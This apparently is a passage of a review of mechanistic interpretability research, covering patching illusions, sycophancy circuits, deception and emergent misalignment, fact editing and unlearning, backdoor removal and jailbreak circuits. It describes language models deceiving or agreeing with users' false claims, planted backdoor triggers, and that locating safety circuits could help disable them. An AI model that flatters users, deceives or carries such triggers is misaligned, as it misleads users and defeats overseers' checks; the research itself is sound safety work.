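Makelov and colleagues called the MLP result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion. A test based on that definition can therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept.

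A toy network from the original paper shows why the definition is hard to apply. It stores its input $x$ as $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals $x$. If the base input is 3 and the source input is 5, copying the third number from the source gives (3, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Copying the component along the diagonal of the first two numbers instead gives (4, 1, 3), which also produces 5. The third number looks like the real route, but Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer makes the diagonal the direct route instead. They answer that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

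Similarly, the MLP in layer 8 could contain two real signals about the names that normally cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely as a general explanation, because their results suggest that such directions exist in every MLP between two components that communicate a feature.

Wu and colleagues also attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Later work gives this some support. Makelov and colleagues trained their directions to push the logit difference as far as possible, and Tanyel and Ayvaz showed that this kind of objective inflates effects. But a better objective would not make the existing MLP direction a good explanation of the model's normal behaviour.

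Atticus Geiger, one of the inventors of DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper. Much of the disagreement is about what a patching experiment has to show. Patching the MLP direction can influence the answer, but the test on the whole MLP gives no evidence that the model normally uses that direction to transmit the order of the names.

### States that no input produces

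Changing a dormant direction puts the network into an unusual state, but ordinary swaps can too. In the earlier "and" network that rotates its inputs, swapping the first neuron gave a pair of hidden values that none of the four inputs produces, whereas swapping the rotated coordinate gave exactly the hidden values for the input (1, 1).

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use the term "divergent" for activations outside a network's normal range, and show that interventions have difficulty avoiding them. Suppose a network's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They prove that exhaustively swapping coordinates eventually produces activations outside the normal region unless that region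 is a box aligned with the coordinates. They also tested three methods used on real models, including Boundless DAS. In each case, the altered activations differed from normal ones by more than normal ones differ among themselves.

Divergence from natural activations is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if a change $v$ to an activation $h$ lies in the null space of the next weight matrix $W$, then $W(h+v)=Wh$. Divergence is also harmless to many claims when later layers use only the sign of a number. Replacing 5 with 1 may then create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, but the network's output stays the same. A change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter an intermediate calculation, so whether it is harmless depends on the claim.

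As an example of a harmful case, Grant and colleagues built a network with three hidden units that answers "A" if their sum is positive and "B" otherwise. They altered the B activations by adding the average difference between the two classes. This intervention is closer to steering than to swapping activations, but it shows how a hidden pathway can produce the expected answer.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
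|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B altered, first case | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B altered, second case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

In the first altered case, the answer changes only because of unit 3, which is inactive in every normal run. The intervention appears to confirm a hypothesis about how the network recognises A, but it works through a mechanism that the network does not use for that task.

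An intervention can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third answer, C, and a number representing the context. After the first alteration, the network answers "A" when this number is below 0.75 and "C" when it is above. Without the alteration, it would not answer "C" for any number below 1. An experimenter who tried only numbers below 0.75 would miss the change.

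### Keeping interventions close to normal activations

Grant and colleagues propose an additional penalty, called the counterfactual latent loss, for training DAS. For each swap, the researcher finds normal activations that have the variable values the swap should produce, and averages them to get a target $h_{CL}$. The penalty on the patched activation $\hat h$ is

$$\mathcal L_{CL}=\tfrac12\lVert\hat h-h_{CL}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{CL})$$

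and training minimises $\mathcal L_{DAS}+\epsilon\mathcal L_{CL}$, where $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty. When the researchers repeated the Alpaca price experiment, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced divergence without lowering IIA.

They also tested a version of the penalty that applies only to the directions representing the algorithm's variables. On artificial data with ten classes, training with this penalty alone reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 0.99. The alignments also transferred better to classes left out of training. Across these tests, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in transfer accuracy.

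The penalty reduces all divergence, harmful or not, and Grant and colleagues say it cannot guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. The average the penalty aims for can also be an unnatural state. In the three-unit network, for example, the average of the two normal A activations gives a sum of zero, so the network would answer "B".

### What to ask of an alignment claim

A reader should expect a study to report:

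1. **An untrained baseline.** Researchers should run the same search on a randomly initialised copy of the network. If the scores are similar, the match says little about what the network learned.
2. **The alignment map and its complexity.** The study should compare the score with those of simpler maps and explain why the chosen map suits the network.
3. **A demanding test set.** The test should change details that the map could have memorised, such as the names in IOI or the price range in the Alpaca task.
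4. **The effect of copying the whole activation.** If this does nothing but a learned part has a large effect, the researchers need independent evidence that the network normally uses that part.
5. **The effect without the null-space part.** This matters particularly for MLP neurons, where a direction may depend on activity that later layers can't read.
6. **The distance from normal activations.** The study should report how unusual the patched states are and repeat the intervention in other contexts.

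## Finding the internal causes of unsafe behaviour

Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a language model agrees. Researchers call this tendency to go along with a user's false beliefs sycophancy. The transcript doesn't show what caused the error. The model may have failed to detect that the claim was false, in which case its developer has to improve its knowledge or its ability to check claims. It may also have detected the error internally and agreed anyway, and then the developer can look for whatever keeps that signal from determining the answer.

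Several teams used patching in 2026 to study the internal causes of sycophancy. Sycophancy suits the method because the test questions have known answers, and each prompt that includes the user's opinion can be paired with the same prompt without it.

### Heads that resist a mistaken user

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models register a user's error but still agree. The study covers twelve open-weight models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, a user proposes a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In another set, which uses different facts, the model judges whether a statement is true or false.

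Pandey scored every attention head on each task by

$$w_{\ell,h}=\big\lVert W_O^{\ell,h}\,(\bar v^{+}_{\ell,h}-\bar v^{-}_{\ell,h})\big\rVert_2$$

where $\bar v^{+}$ and $\bar v^{-}$ are the head's average outputs on wrong and right answers, and $W_O$ is the matrix that writes them to the residual stream. A high score means that the head writes something different when the claim is wrong. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and 13 of the top 15 for sycophancy were also in the top 15 for false statements, where chance would give about one. Across the twelve models, the two lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%. In seven models that Pandey also instructed to lie, 25% to 74% of the top heads for lying were on the sycophancy list.

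Setting the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised its agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed, from 69% to 70%. These heads therefore reduce sycophancy when active. Zeroing other heads with equally large output weights had about a sixth of the effect on the logit difference.

Path patching then showed that the tasks share connections as well as heads. Across 275 connections in Gemma-2-2B, the effects on sycophancy and on false statements had a correlation of 0.993. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the correlations between sycophancy and the two kinds of lying were 0.988 to 0.995. Many of the heads also respond to matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but for these they write in a direction almost perpendicular to the one for factual errors.

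### Where the evidence for these heads is weak

The score measures how much a head's output changes, not whether the change affects the answer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, treats such rankings as a way to pick candidates for further inspection. Pandey checked the ranking by patching heads one at a time in three small models.

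| Model | Shared top heads by score | Shared top heads by patching |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 of 19 | 11 of 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 of 32 | 3 of 15 |

The three shared heads in Llama-3.1-8B are still more than the 0.2 or so expected by chance, but far below the two-thirds overlap estimated from the score. Patching single heads took too much computation in models with 32 billion parameters or more, so the score is the only evidence of overlap in those models.

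The heads' effect also varies between models. In Qwen3-8B, which agreed with every mistaken user in the test, zeroing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points instead of raising it. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the 57 shared heads with their averages changed agreement by 3.5 points, no more than replacing random heads did. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, which is plausible because backup heads often compensate in smaller models, but the result would be the same if the heads mattered little. Copying the heads' activations from clean runs recovered only about 13% of the effect in this model. Removing the direction that separates wrong claims from right ones had larger effects, but Pandey removed it from the whole residual stream, so this doesn't show that these heads are responsible.

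### How a stated opinion reaches the answer

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that push a model towards agreeing with the user. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct four-choice science questions, both alone and with a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)". A third version had no opinion but swapped the labels of two choices, so that the right answer moved from, say, D to B. Comparing the three versions separates the effect of an opinion from the model's ordinary process of finding the answer.

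The researchers first patched the last token's residual stream from the plain version into the label-swapped one. This had almost no effect until layer 17, where the model begins to retrieve an answer. When they patched it into the version with the opinion, the original answer began to recover around layer 12. The user's opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before retrieval. Using probes, the researchers also found that certain early heads carried the user's choice but little information about the correct one, while later heads carried whichever answer the model was about to give.

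Patching the four most influential early heads cut sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%. The starting figure is 100% because Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which a false opinion had changed the model's correct answer. A false opinion could change the answers to about a third of the questions the model reliably knew. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

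The four heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice rather than the answer. When the researchers copied an early head's output into an unrelated question, it promoted the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as a late head's output did. Most of the same heads mattered when the user described the answer without naming it. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", just four of the top ten heads were the same. Some of the others encoded the model's original answer and appeared to suppress it.

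Patching the early heads lowers sycophancy, whereas silencing Pandey's heads in Gemma-2-2B raises it. These results are compatible because the two studies compared different prompts. Pandey compared wrong opinions with right ones, so a head that carries any opinion equally well would not stand out. Chen and colleagues compared an opinion with none, and they suggest that Pandey's heads reflect truthfulness instead. They also explain the failure differently. In their account, the opinion biases the search for an answer before the model has found one, so there may be no finished correct answer to override.

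### Pressure from other models

AI agents often receive answers from other models as well as from users. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 400 humanities questions that it answered correctly on its own. They added messages from three other models, all supporting the same wrong answer. Llama switched to that answer on 75.75% of questions when the messages appeared in the user's turn, and on about 98% when they appeared as its own earlier replies or as tool output.

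Copying the clean residual stream into the pressured run had no effect up to layer 12. It recovered over a third of the lost probability at layer 14 and 96.8% from layer 18 onwards. A late patch restores most of the answer almost automatically, because it overwrites everything at the position where the model replies. The point where recovery begins is more informative, and it is close to where Chen and colleagues found the user's opinion entering the same model. In both studies, the wrong answer becomes readable at about layer 17. When Kumarappan and Mujoo patched attention and MLP outputs separately in these layers, only attention had a measurable effect.

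They describe the mechanism as suppression. They took the 100 features at layer 19 that pressure had changed most and reset them to their normal values, which lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 21.9 percentage points. Resetting only the features that pressure had weakened produced most of this drop, 15.6 points. But resetting all 100 raised the probability of the right answer by only 3.5 points, and the rest of the lost probability went to other wrong answers. This pattern resembles what Chen and colleagues found for "Are you sure?" more than what they found for stated opinions.

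### What alignment training changes

Circuit studies suggest that much of the mechanism behind sycophancy exists before alignment training, although that training is often blamed because human raters sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared four base models, which had only learned to predict text, with their instruction-tuned versions. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the base models gave in at least as often as the tuned ones. Chen and colleagues found that seven of the ten main opinion heads were already present in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Instruction tuning then more than doubled the average effect of the ten main heads, while the heads that retrieve answers stayed almost the same.

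Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, followed the mechanism through training. They used four kinds of misleading cue: the user suggests an answer, the prompt falsely attributes an earlier answer to the model, the prompt includes an irrelevant remark about a wrong choice, or the prompt shows the same question earlier with the wrong label. In three models, patching the same eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that these cues had changed, compared with at most 8% for random heads. Fine-tuning the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing such cues, made it follow cues in chat format as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples.

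The researchers also compared checkpoints before and after the final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The effect of cues grew in 12 of 13 tests. In two smaller models, they ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. This moved the effect of suggested answers 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level, so the change in attention explains most of the difference.

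Some training reduces sycophancy. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base as Llama-3.1-70B but newer alignment training, and it agreed sycophantically in 3.5% of cases instead of 39%. Pandey found that the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. In a controlled test, Pandey trained Mistral-7B on 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies, which cut its sycophancy from 28% to 2%. A probe trained to distinguish mistaken users from correct ones still distinguished false statements from true ones about as well as before.

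Pandey concludes that alignment training "masks but does not remove" the circuit. The circuit carries an error signal that helps a model contradict mistaken users, which developers would want to keep. Its survival doesn't show that whatever causes agreement has also survived. Removing the direction that separates wrong claims from right ones gives better evidence of a hidden danger. This raised sycophancy by 10.5 percentage points in the older Llama and by 27 points in the newer one. The newer model therefore depends on the signal to avoid agreeing, and a prompt that weakened the signal might bring the old behaviour back. Even then, its sycophancy rate would be about 30%, well below the older model's.

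### Does the model know that the user is wrong?

Pandey uses "lying" for a signal that separates true from false statements and explicitly makes no claim about conscious knowledge or intent. The paper's title and its conclusion that the model "registers the user is wrong, and agrees anyway" go further. Establishing that conclusion would require finding the signal in the cases where the model agreed. Gemma-2-2B agreed with mistaken users only 28% of the time before any intervention, so averages over all its prompts mostly reflect cases where it did not agree.

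Qwen3-8B provides a better test because it always agreed with the user. A probe trained to distinguish its activations for mistaken and correct users also distinguished false statements from true ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85. Its activations therefore contained information about the error that its replies did not reflect. But it scored 50% on the direct true-or-false questions, which a model would also get by always giving the same answer. Calling this information knowledge is hard to justify if the model can't use it even when asked directly.

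The signal might also be part of producing the reply rather than a judgement that precedes it. In Gemma, the shared direction raises the logits of words such as "none" and "nothing" and lowers those of "yes" and "agreed". Heads that help produce the word "no" would show the same pattern, and silencing them would also increase agreement. Pandey's result on factual accuracy doesn't rule this out, and it shows that Gemma can judge true and false statements without these heads.

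Pandey also compared prompts on which the model resisted with those on which it gave in. In Gemma, the intermediate predictions for the two groups differed most about three-quarters of the way through the network, and the difference then shrank by more than half. Pandey interprets this as the model detecting the error and then overriding that detection. However, if the model detected the error equally well in both groups, their predictions should have stayed similar until the override, but they differed most before it. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such peak.

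Observing attention alone is also unreliable. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) describes a head whose attention shifted more than any other's when the model took on a sycophantic persona, but removing the head barely changed the output. Even a direction that tracks truth may change with context, so a probe fitted to honest answers could misread dishonest ones. *Representations in Motion* (2026) studies how this direction rotates when a model is told to lie, and patches the heads that drive the lying to see whether they also cause the rotation.

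These studies support the narrower conclusion that some models contain information about a user's error that does not determine the models' replies. Whether a model retrieves the right answer and then gives a different one probably depends on the kind of pressure.

### Deception and bias

Researchers have applied the same approach to deception that models were not instructed to perform. *The Point of No Return* (2026) looks for the sentence in a model's written reasoning at which it commits to deceiving. It then replaces the outputs of selected heads across that sentence with those from an honest continuation. One control uses activations from unrelated deceptive reasoning to test whether the honest content matters or any disturbance would have the same effect. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) instead found a cluster of ten learned features. Steering the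 two labelled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality" together had a significantly larger effect than steering other pairs. This shows that the features can control deception, but a model might still deceive through another mechanism.

Patching studies of bias have mostly pointed to early layers. *It's How You Ask* (2026) used 1,034 pairs of prompts that differed in wording associated with men or women, and found that patching the early layers changed the output most. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) assigned models an identity in the prompt and found that patching early MLPs reduced certain heads' attention to words about race. Locating a bias is of limited use if the same components also handle ordinary language, so *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) patches the connections behind "us versus them" bias and also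 measures grammar, common-sense reasoning and text prediction.

### Misbehaviour that spreads after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of harmful example, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful advice, one each for medicine, finance and extreme sports. They copied each attention head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activations in a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies.

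They then ran each fine-tuned model with its own top five heads reset to the original model's outputs.

| Topic of the harmful advice | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads reset | With random heads reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained as coherent as before. The test used only nine prompts and one small model. Resetting a head also removes changes that reached it from earlier layers, so the heads may transmit the misalignment without being where training created it.

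*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the behaviour to directions that exist before fine-tuning, much as the opinion heads exist before alignment. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes why misalignment spreads as an open question, and cites evidence that models can become misaligned in different ways, so a circuit found in one fine-tuned model may not explain misalignment in another.

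### What a developer could do with the diagnosis

A diagnosis can show which tests a developer needs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses mostly the same opinion heads whether the user names an answer or describes it, but not when the user only expresses doubt. A model could therefore pass tests of one kind of pressure and still fail on the other. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes agreeing with a user from deferring to a cited source. Developers also have reason to measure sycophancy after every training stage, since the training studies show that ordinary assistant tuning and reinforcement learning can both strengthen it.

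Developers might also monitor the error signal in deployed models. Pandey's probes reached areas under the curve of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models but only 0.61 in a fourth, and Pandey estimates that a deployed monitor would need about 0.9 with few false alarms. Anyone with access to the weights could use the diagnosis to make a model more sycophantic by silencing the heads.

Kumarappan and Mujoo recommend including a dissenter in systems of several models. When one of the three other models argued for the right answer, the subject model's rate of giving in fell from 75.75% to 5.25%. Patching indicated that the dissenter kept layers 14 to 18 close to their normal state. However, a developer could have discovered this remedy from behaviour alone, and it requires a model that gets the answer right.

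Acting directly on the located parts is harder. Gupta and colleagues found that patching the attention heads they had located reversed only 15.6% of changed answers in Gemma-2-2B and 7.1% in Llama-3.1-8B when the models replied in their own words instead of choosing a letter. In Gemma, reducing attention to the user's suggestion by 90% removed 75% of the errors that wrong suggestions had added, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct suggestions had added.

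## Repairing a model at the located parts

A developer who knows which components produce a behaviour can change only those components. Such a repair should have fewer side effects than retraining the whole model. It should also last longer, because it removes the mechanism behind the behaviour instead of training the model not to show it. The sycophancy studies give some reason to doubt that the side effects will be fewer, since reducing Gemma's attention to users' suggestions removed the benefit of correct suggestions along with the harm of wrong ones.

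In their survey of practical methods, Zhang and colleagues separate locating a component from changing it. Ablation can do both. Researchers switch a component off to measure its effect, and they can leave it off as a repair. Other repairs permanently update the weights of the chosen components and freeze the rest. Steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, doesn't have to start from a located component.

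### Where to edit a fact

The dispute over this claim began with research on factual recall. In a 2022 study, Kevin Meng and colleagues traced factual recall to MLPs in the early-middle layers and used that result to decide where to edit. Their method, ROME, changes the output matrix $W$ of one MLP to $W+uv^\top$. The vector $v$ makes the change respond to a particular subject, such as the Space Needle, and the MLP then adds $u$ to the residual stream to promote a new answer.

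Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing a fact shows which layer to edit. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. For each fact, they added noise to the subject's embeddings, restored the MLP outputs in five adjacent layers, and measured how far the true answer recovered. They then used ROME at nine different layers to make the model give a false answer. The two measures were

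$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{noised}}},\qquad \text{rewrite score}=\frac{q_{\text{after}}-q_{\text{before}}}{1-q_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the true answer and $q$ that of the false one. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, which noise reduces to 0.001. If restoring some layers brought it back to 0.37, their tracing effect would be 0.40.

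Facts with a large tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to rewrite there, which suggests that tracing does not identify the best place to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

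Tracing has little variation to predict in these figures, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Failures at that last layer probably account for most of the variance that the choice of layer explains. However, Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection between tracing results and editing success with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets. The high scores also weaken the claim that the located layer stores the fact, because a successful edit there is no evidence of storage if edits work almost anywhere.

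Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Tracing was most informative when the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise added to the subject, which is nearly the same task as tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer for each fact.

A likely explanation is that an edited later MLP can add a new answer to the residual stream and outweigh the old one, even though the weights that supplied the old answer haven't changed. The edit would get a full rewrite score while the original fact was still in the model.

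### Erasing a fact or hiding it

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a trained model, so any knowledge that remains matters more than the model's output on one prompt. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) confirmed that causal tracing and attribution patching are poor guides to where to edit. They attributed this to the methods measuring a component's effect on the output. That effect can be large because the component extracts a fact from the residual stream and formats it as an answer. Disabling the component leaves the fact available to any other component that can read it.

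They looked instead for the MLPs that look up facts in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For a dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports, they trained probes to read the sport after each layer and chose the early layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest, such as layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B. General facts don't fall into a few categories that a probe can learn, so they used path patching for those. They first found the components that write the answer directly to the output, then the MLPs that affect the answer most through those components.

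The researchers then fine-tuned only the chosen weights, rewarding the model for forgetting the target facts and keeping the others. The table shows the results of making models forget which athletes play basketball. MMLU is an exam covering many academic subjects.

| Weights trained | Basketball recalled, original question | Basketball recalled, multiple choice | Other sports recalled | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
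| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.995 | 0.613 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.998 | 0.611 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 1.000 | 0.602 |
| Random components | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.980 | 0.612 |
| All MLPs | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.994 | 0.606 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.985 | 0.595 |

Training the components found by attribution patching seems to work perfectly until the question becomes multiple choice, when the model again picks basketball 77% of the time. Training the lookup MLPs instead lowers this to 11.0%. The advantage over training the whole model, which gives 19.6%, is much smaller, and both rates are below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports.

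A second test measured how easily the knowledge returns. The researchers made the models give false sports for 16 or 64 athletes, then retrained them on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at the parts that causal tracing located recovered up to 63% of the lost accuracy, while those edited at the lookup MLPs recovered about 20%. A probe could also still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited at parts located by causal tracing or attribution patching.

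However, according to an appendix, models trained without localisation were "competitive" at resisting relearning, as were those trained at random components. The evidence that editing at the right place is better than not localising is therefore weaker than the evidence that editing at the wrong place is worse. The relearning test was also informative on only one task. When the models had to forget a whole sport, every version relearned it completely, and on general facts none recovered more than 7%.

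The located part is large. For one set of 16 general facts, the lookup MLPs contained 1.13 billion weights. Attribution patching selected only 9% of those weights, and causal tracing selected 36%. Both methods also selected large parts of the extraction mechanism.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they tested different things. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing doesn't show where to edit a model so that it gives a new answer. Guo and colleagues found that, in some tests, a more detailed account of the mechanism helped to remove the old answer.

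### When the storage location is known

Later work continued to question whether unlearning has to target particular weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, concluded from controlled experiments that no fixed set of weights has to change for unlearning to work. But *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) located weight vectors that encode particular concepts and found that existing unlearning methods barely alter them. These methods mostly suppress the vectors while the model runs. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to extract with adversarial prompts.

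Suppressing knowledge can itself leave a trace. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested the inner layers of a model after standard unlearning and found a score of about 0.2, where chance was 0.5. A score that far below chance still reveals the answer, because someone could reverse the prediction. A method that stops neurons from merely counteracting the knowledge brought the score to about 0.5 and made the knowledge harder to restore by retraining.

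None of these studies could check whether a method had found the right weights, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by choosing the location in advance. They trained models with one and seven billion parameters on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Text about a group could update only that group's own 5% of the eligible weights. The models then had to forget people from three groups and remember people from the other three.

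The researchers tested three unlearning methods. SimNPO can change weights anywhere, MemFlex uses gradients to select modules, and AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, edits early and middle layers that earlier causal tracing had suggested. They scored each method by the probability that a randomly chosen weight holding the unwanted details showed stronger signs of the edit than a randomly chosen weight that didn't hold them. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. An "oracle" method that was given the weights to change scored 0.915, but SimNPO stopped the model from giving the addresses almost as completely.

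The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on other people's details and then asked up to 200 times for each forgotten address. Models edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many addresses, SimNPO models leaked some, and the oracle leaked the fewest. The oracle used a very simple training objective, so its advantage came from where it made the changes. But SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did on phone and driver's licence numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model.

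These results support precise repair in principle, but LACUNA is a harsh test of current methods because it scatters each group's weights at random through the network, so no layer or head is a better target than another. Methods that choose whole components can hardly succeed there, although they might in an ordinary model that stores information in particular layers or heads. Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not confine memories this way. They suggest that developers who train on sensitive data could confine it to chosen weights from the start.

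*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a related idea without needing to know where the unwanted knowledge is stored. It measures whether an update concentrates on weights that matter for that knowledge and spares those that matter for other knowledge. Across several unlearning methods and model families, this selectivity predicted resistance to relearning more reliably than the total distance the weights had moved. The paper also uses the measure to improve resistance, though this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities.

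### Cutting out a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted during training, that makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. It should be easier to locate than a fact, because one short round of fine-tuning adds the whole behaviour. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) planted three kinds of backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. One made the model refuse ordinary requests, another made it produce harmful content, and the third made it misclassify news stories written as poetry.

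To find the responsible neurons, the researchers learned on-or-off masks by gradient descent, much as Edge Pruning does for edges. They trained two masks together, with a penalty that discouraged overlap. The first kept a small circuit that reproduced the backdoor. The second kept almost the whole model, which had to respond normally even when the trigger was present. The researchers then repaired the model by ablating the neurons that the second mask left out.

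| Model and backdoor | Neurons ablated | Attack success, original dataset | Attack success, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0.4% |
| Llama, harmful content | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% |
| Llama, wrong label | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% |
| Qwen, harmful content | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% |
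| Qwen, wrong label | 0.08% | 100% → 10.9% | 100% → 6.6% |

The headline result, a fall from 100% to 0.4%, is the best case on new data. The backdoor triggered by poetry still worked 30% of the time in Llama, perhaps because a writing style is harder to isolate than a fixed phrase.

Yu and colleagues also report that the Llama model without the refusal backdoor kept over 99% of its general ability. That figure is an average over three benchmarks. Mathematics fell from 72.5% to 72.0% and MMLU from 68.8% to 67.2%, while a test of everyday situations rose slightly. These checks are essential because a ruined model can also have a low attack success rate. When they removed the technique that keeps the masks strictly on or off during training, attack success fell to zero, but so did the model's mathematics score.

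The size of the circuit depends on whether the goal is to disable a behavior or to run it. Ablating 0.42% of neurons stopped the refusal backdoor in Llama, but the circuit that could run the backdoor by itself contained about 1.7%. Disabling a mechanism may require ablating only some of its parts. The masks were also trained on prompts containing the trigger, so a defender would have to know the trigger already, and finding an unknown backdoor is a harder problem.

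The researchers compared localised repair with repair that ignores location. They fine-tuned the backdoored models on clean data, either updating only the located circuit or using LoRA, a standard method that trains small matrices added to the model. Both reduced attack success to zero. In Llama, the mathematics scores were also nearly the same, at 68.4% for the circuit and 68.8% for LoRA. Localisation meant training only about 2% of the model's weights, but it didn't produce a better repair.

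Locating the relevant parts helped more in protecting a model's existing safeguards. Training a model to be more helpful can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Yu and colleagues report that leaving the located safety circuit out of this training preserved 96.5% of safety. The figure matches the average share of harmless replies that the two models gave to a set of harmful requests.

| Share of harmless replies | Before training | After LoRA | After training with the located circuit |
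|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.5% | 89.8% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Average | 97.3% | 93.7% | 96.5% |

The gain over LoRA is therefore 2.8 percentage points, with slightly better mathematics scores in both models. The paper is inconsistent about the training method. The abstract describes keeping the safety circuit out of training, but the method section describes updating only the located circuit.

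Yu and colleagues acknowledge that people could also use knowledge of where a model's safety mechanisms lie to disable them.

### Changing the first word of a jailbroken reply

Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) looked for the circuit that makes Llama-2-7B-chat begin its reply to such prompts with "Sure". The study used two sets of jailbreak prompts, one about hacking and theft, and the other about harmful requests in general, with 100 prompts for finding a circuit and 50 for testing it.

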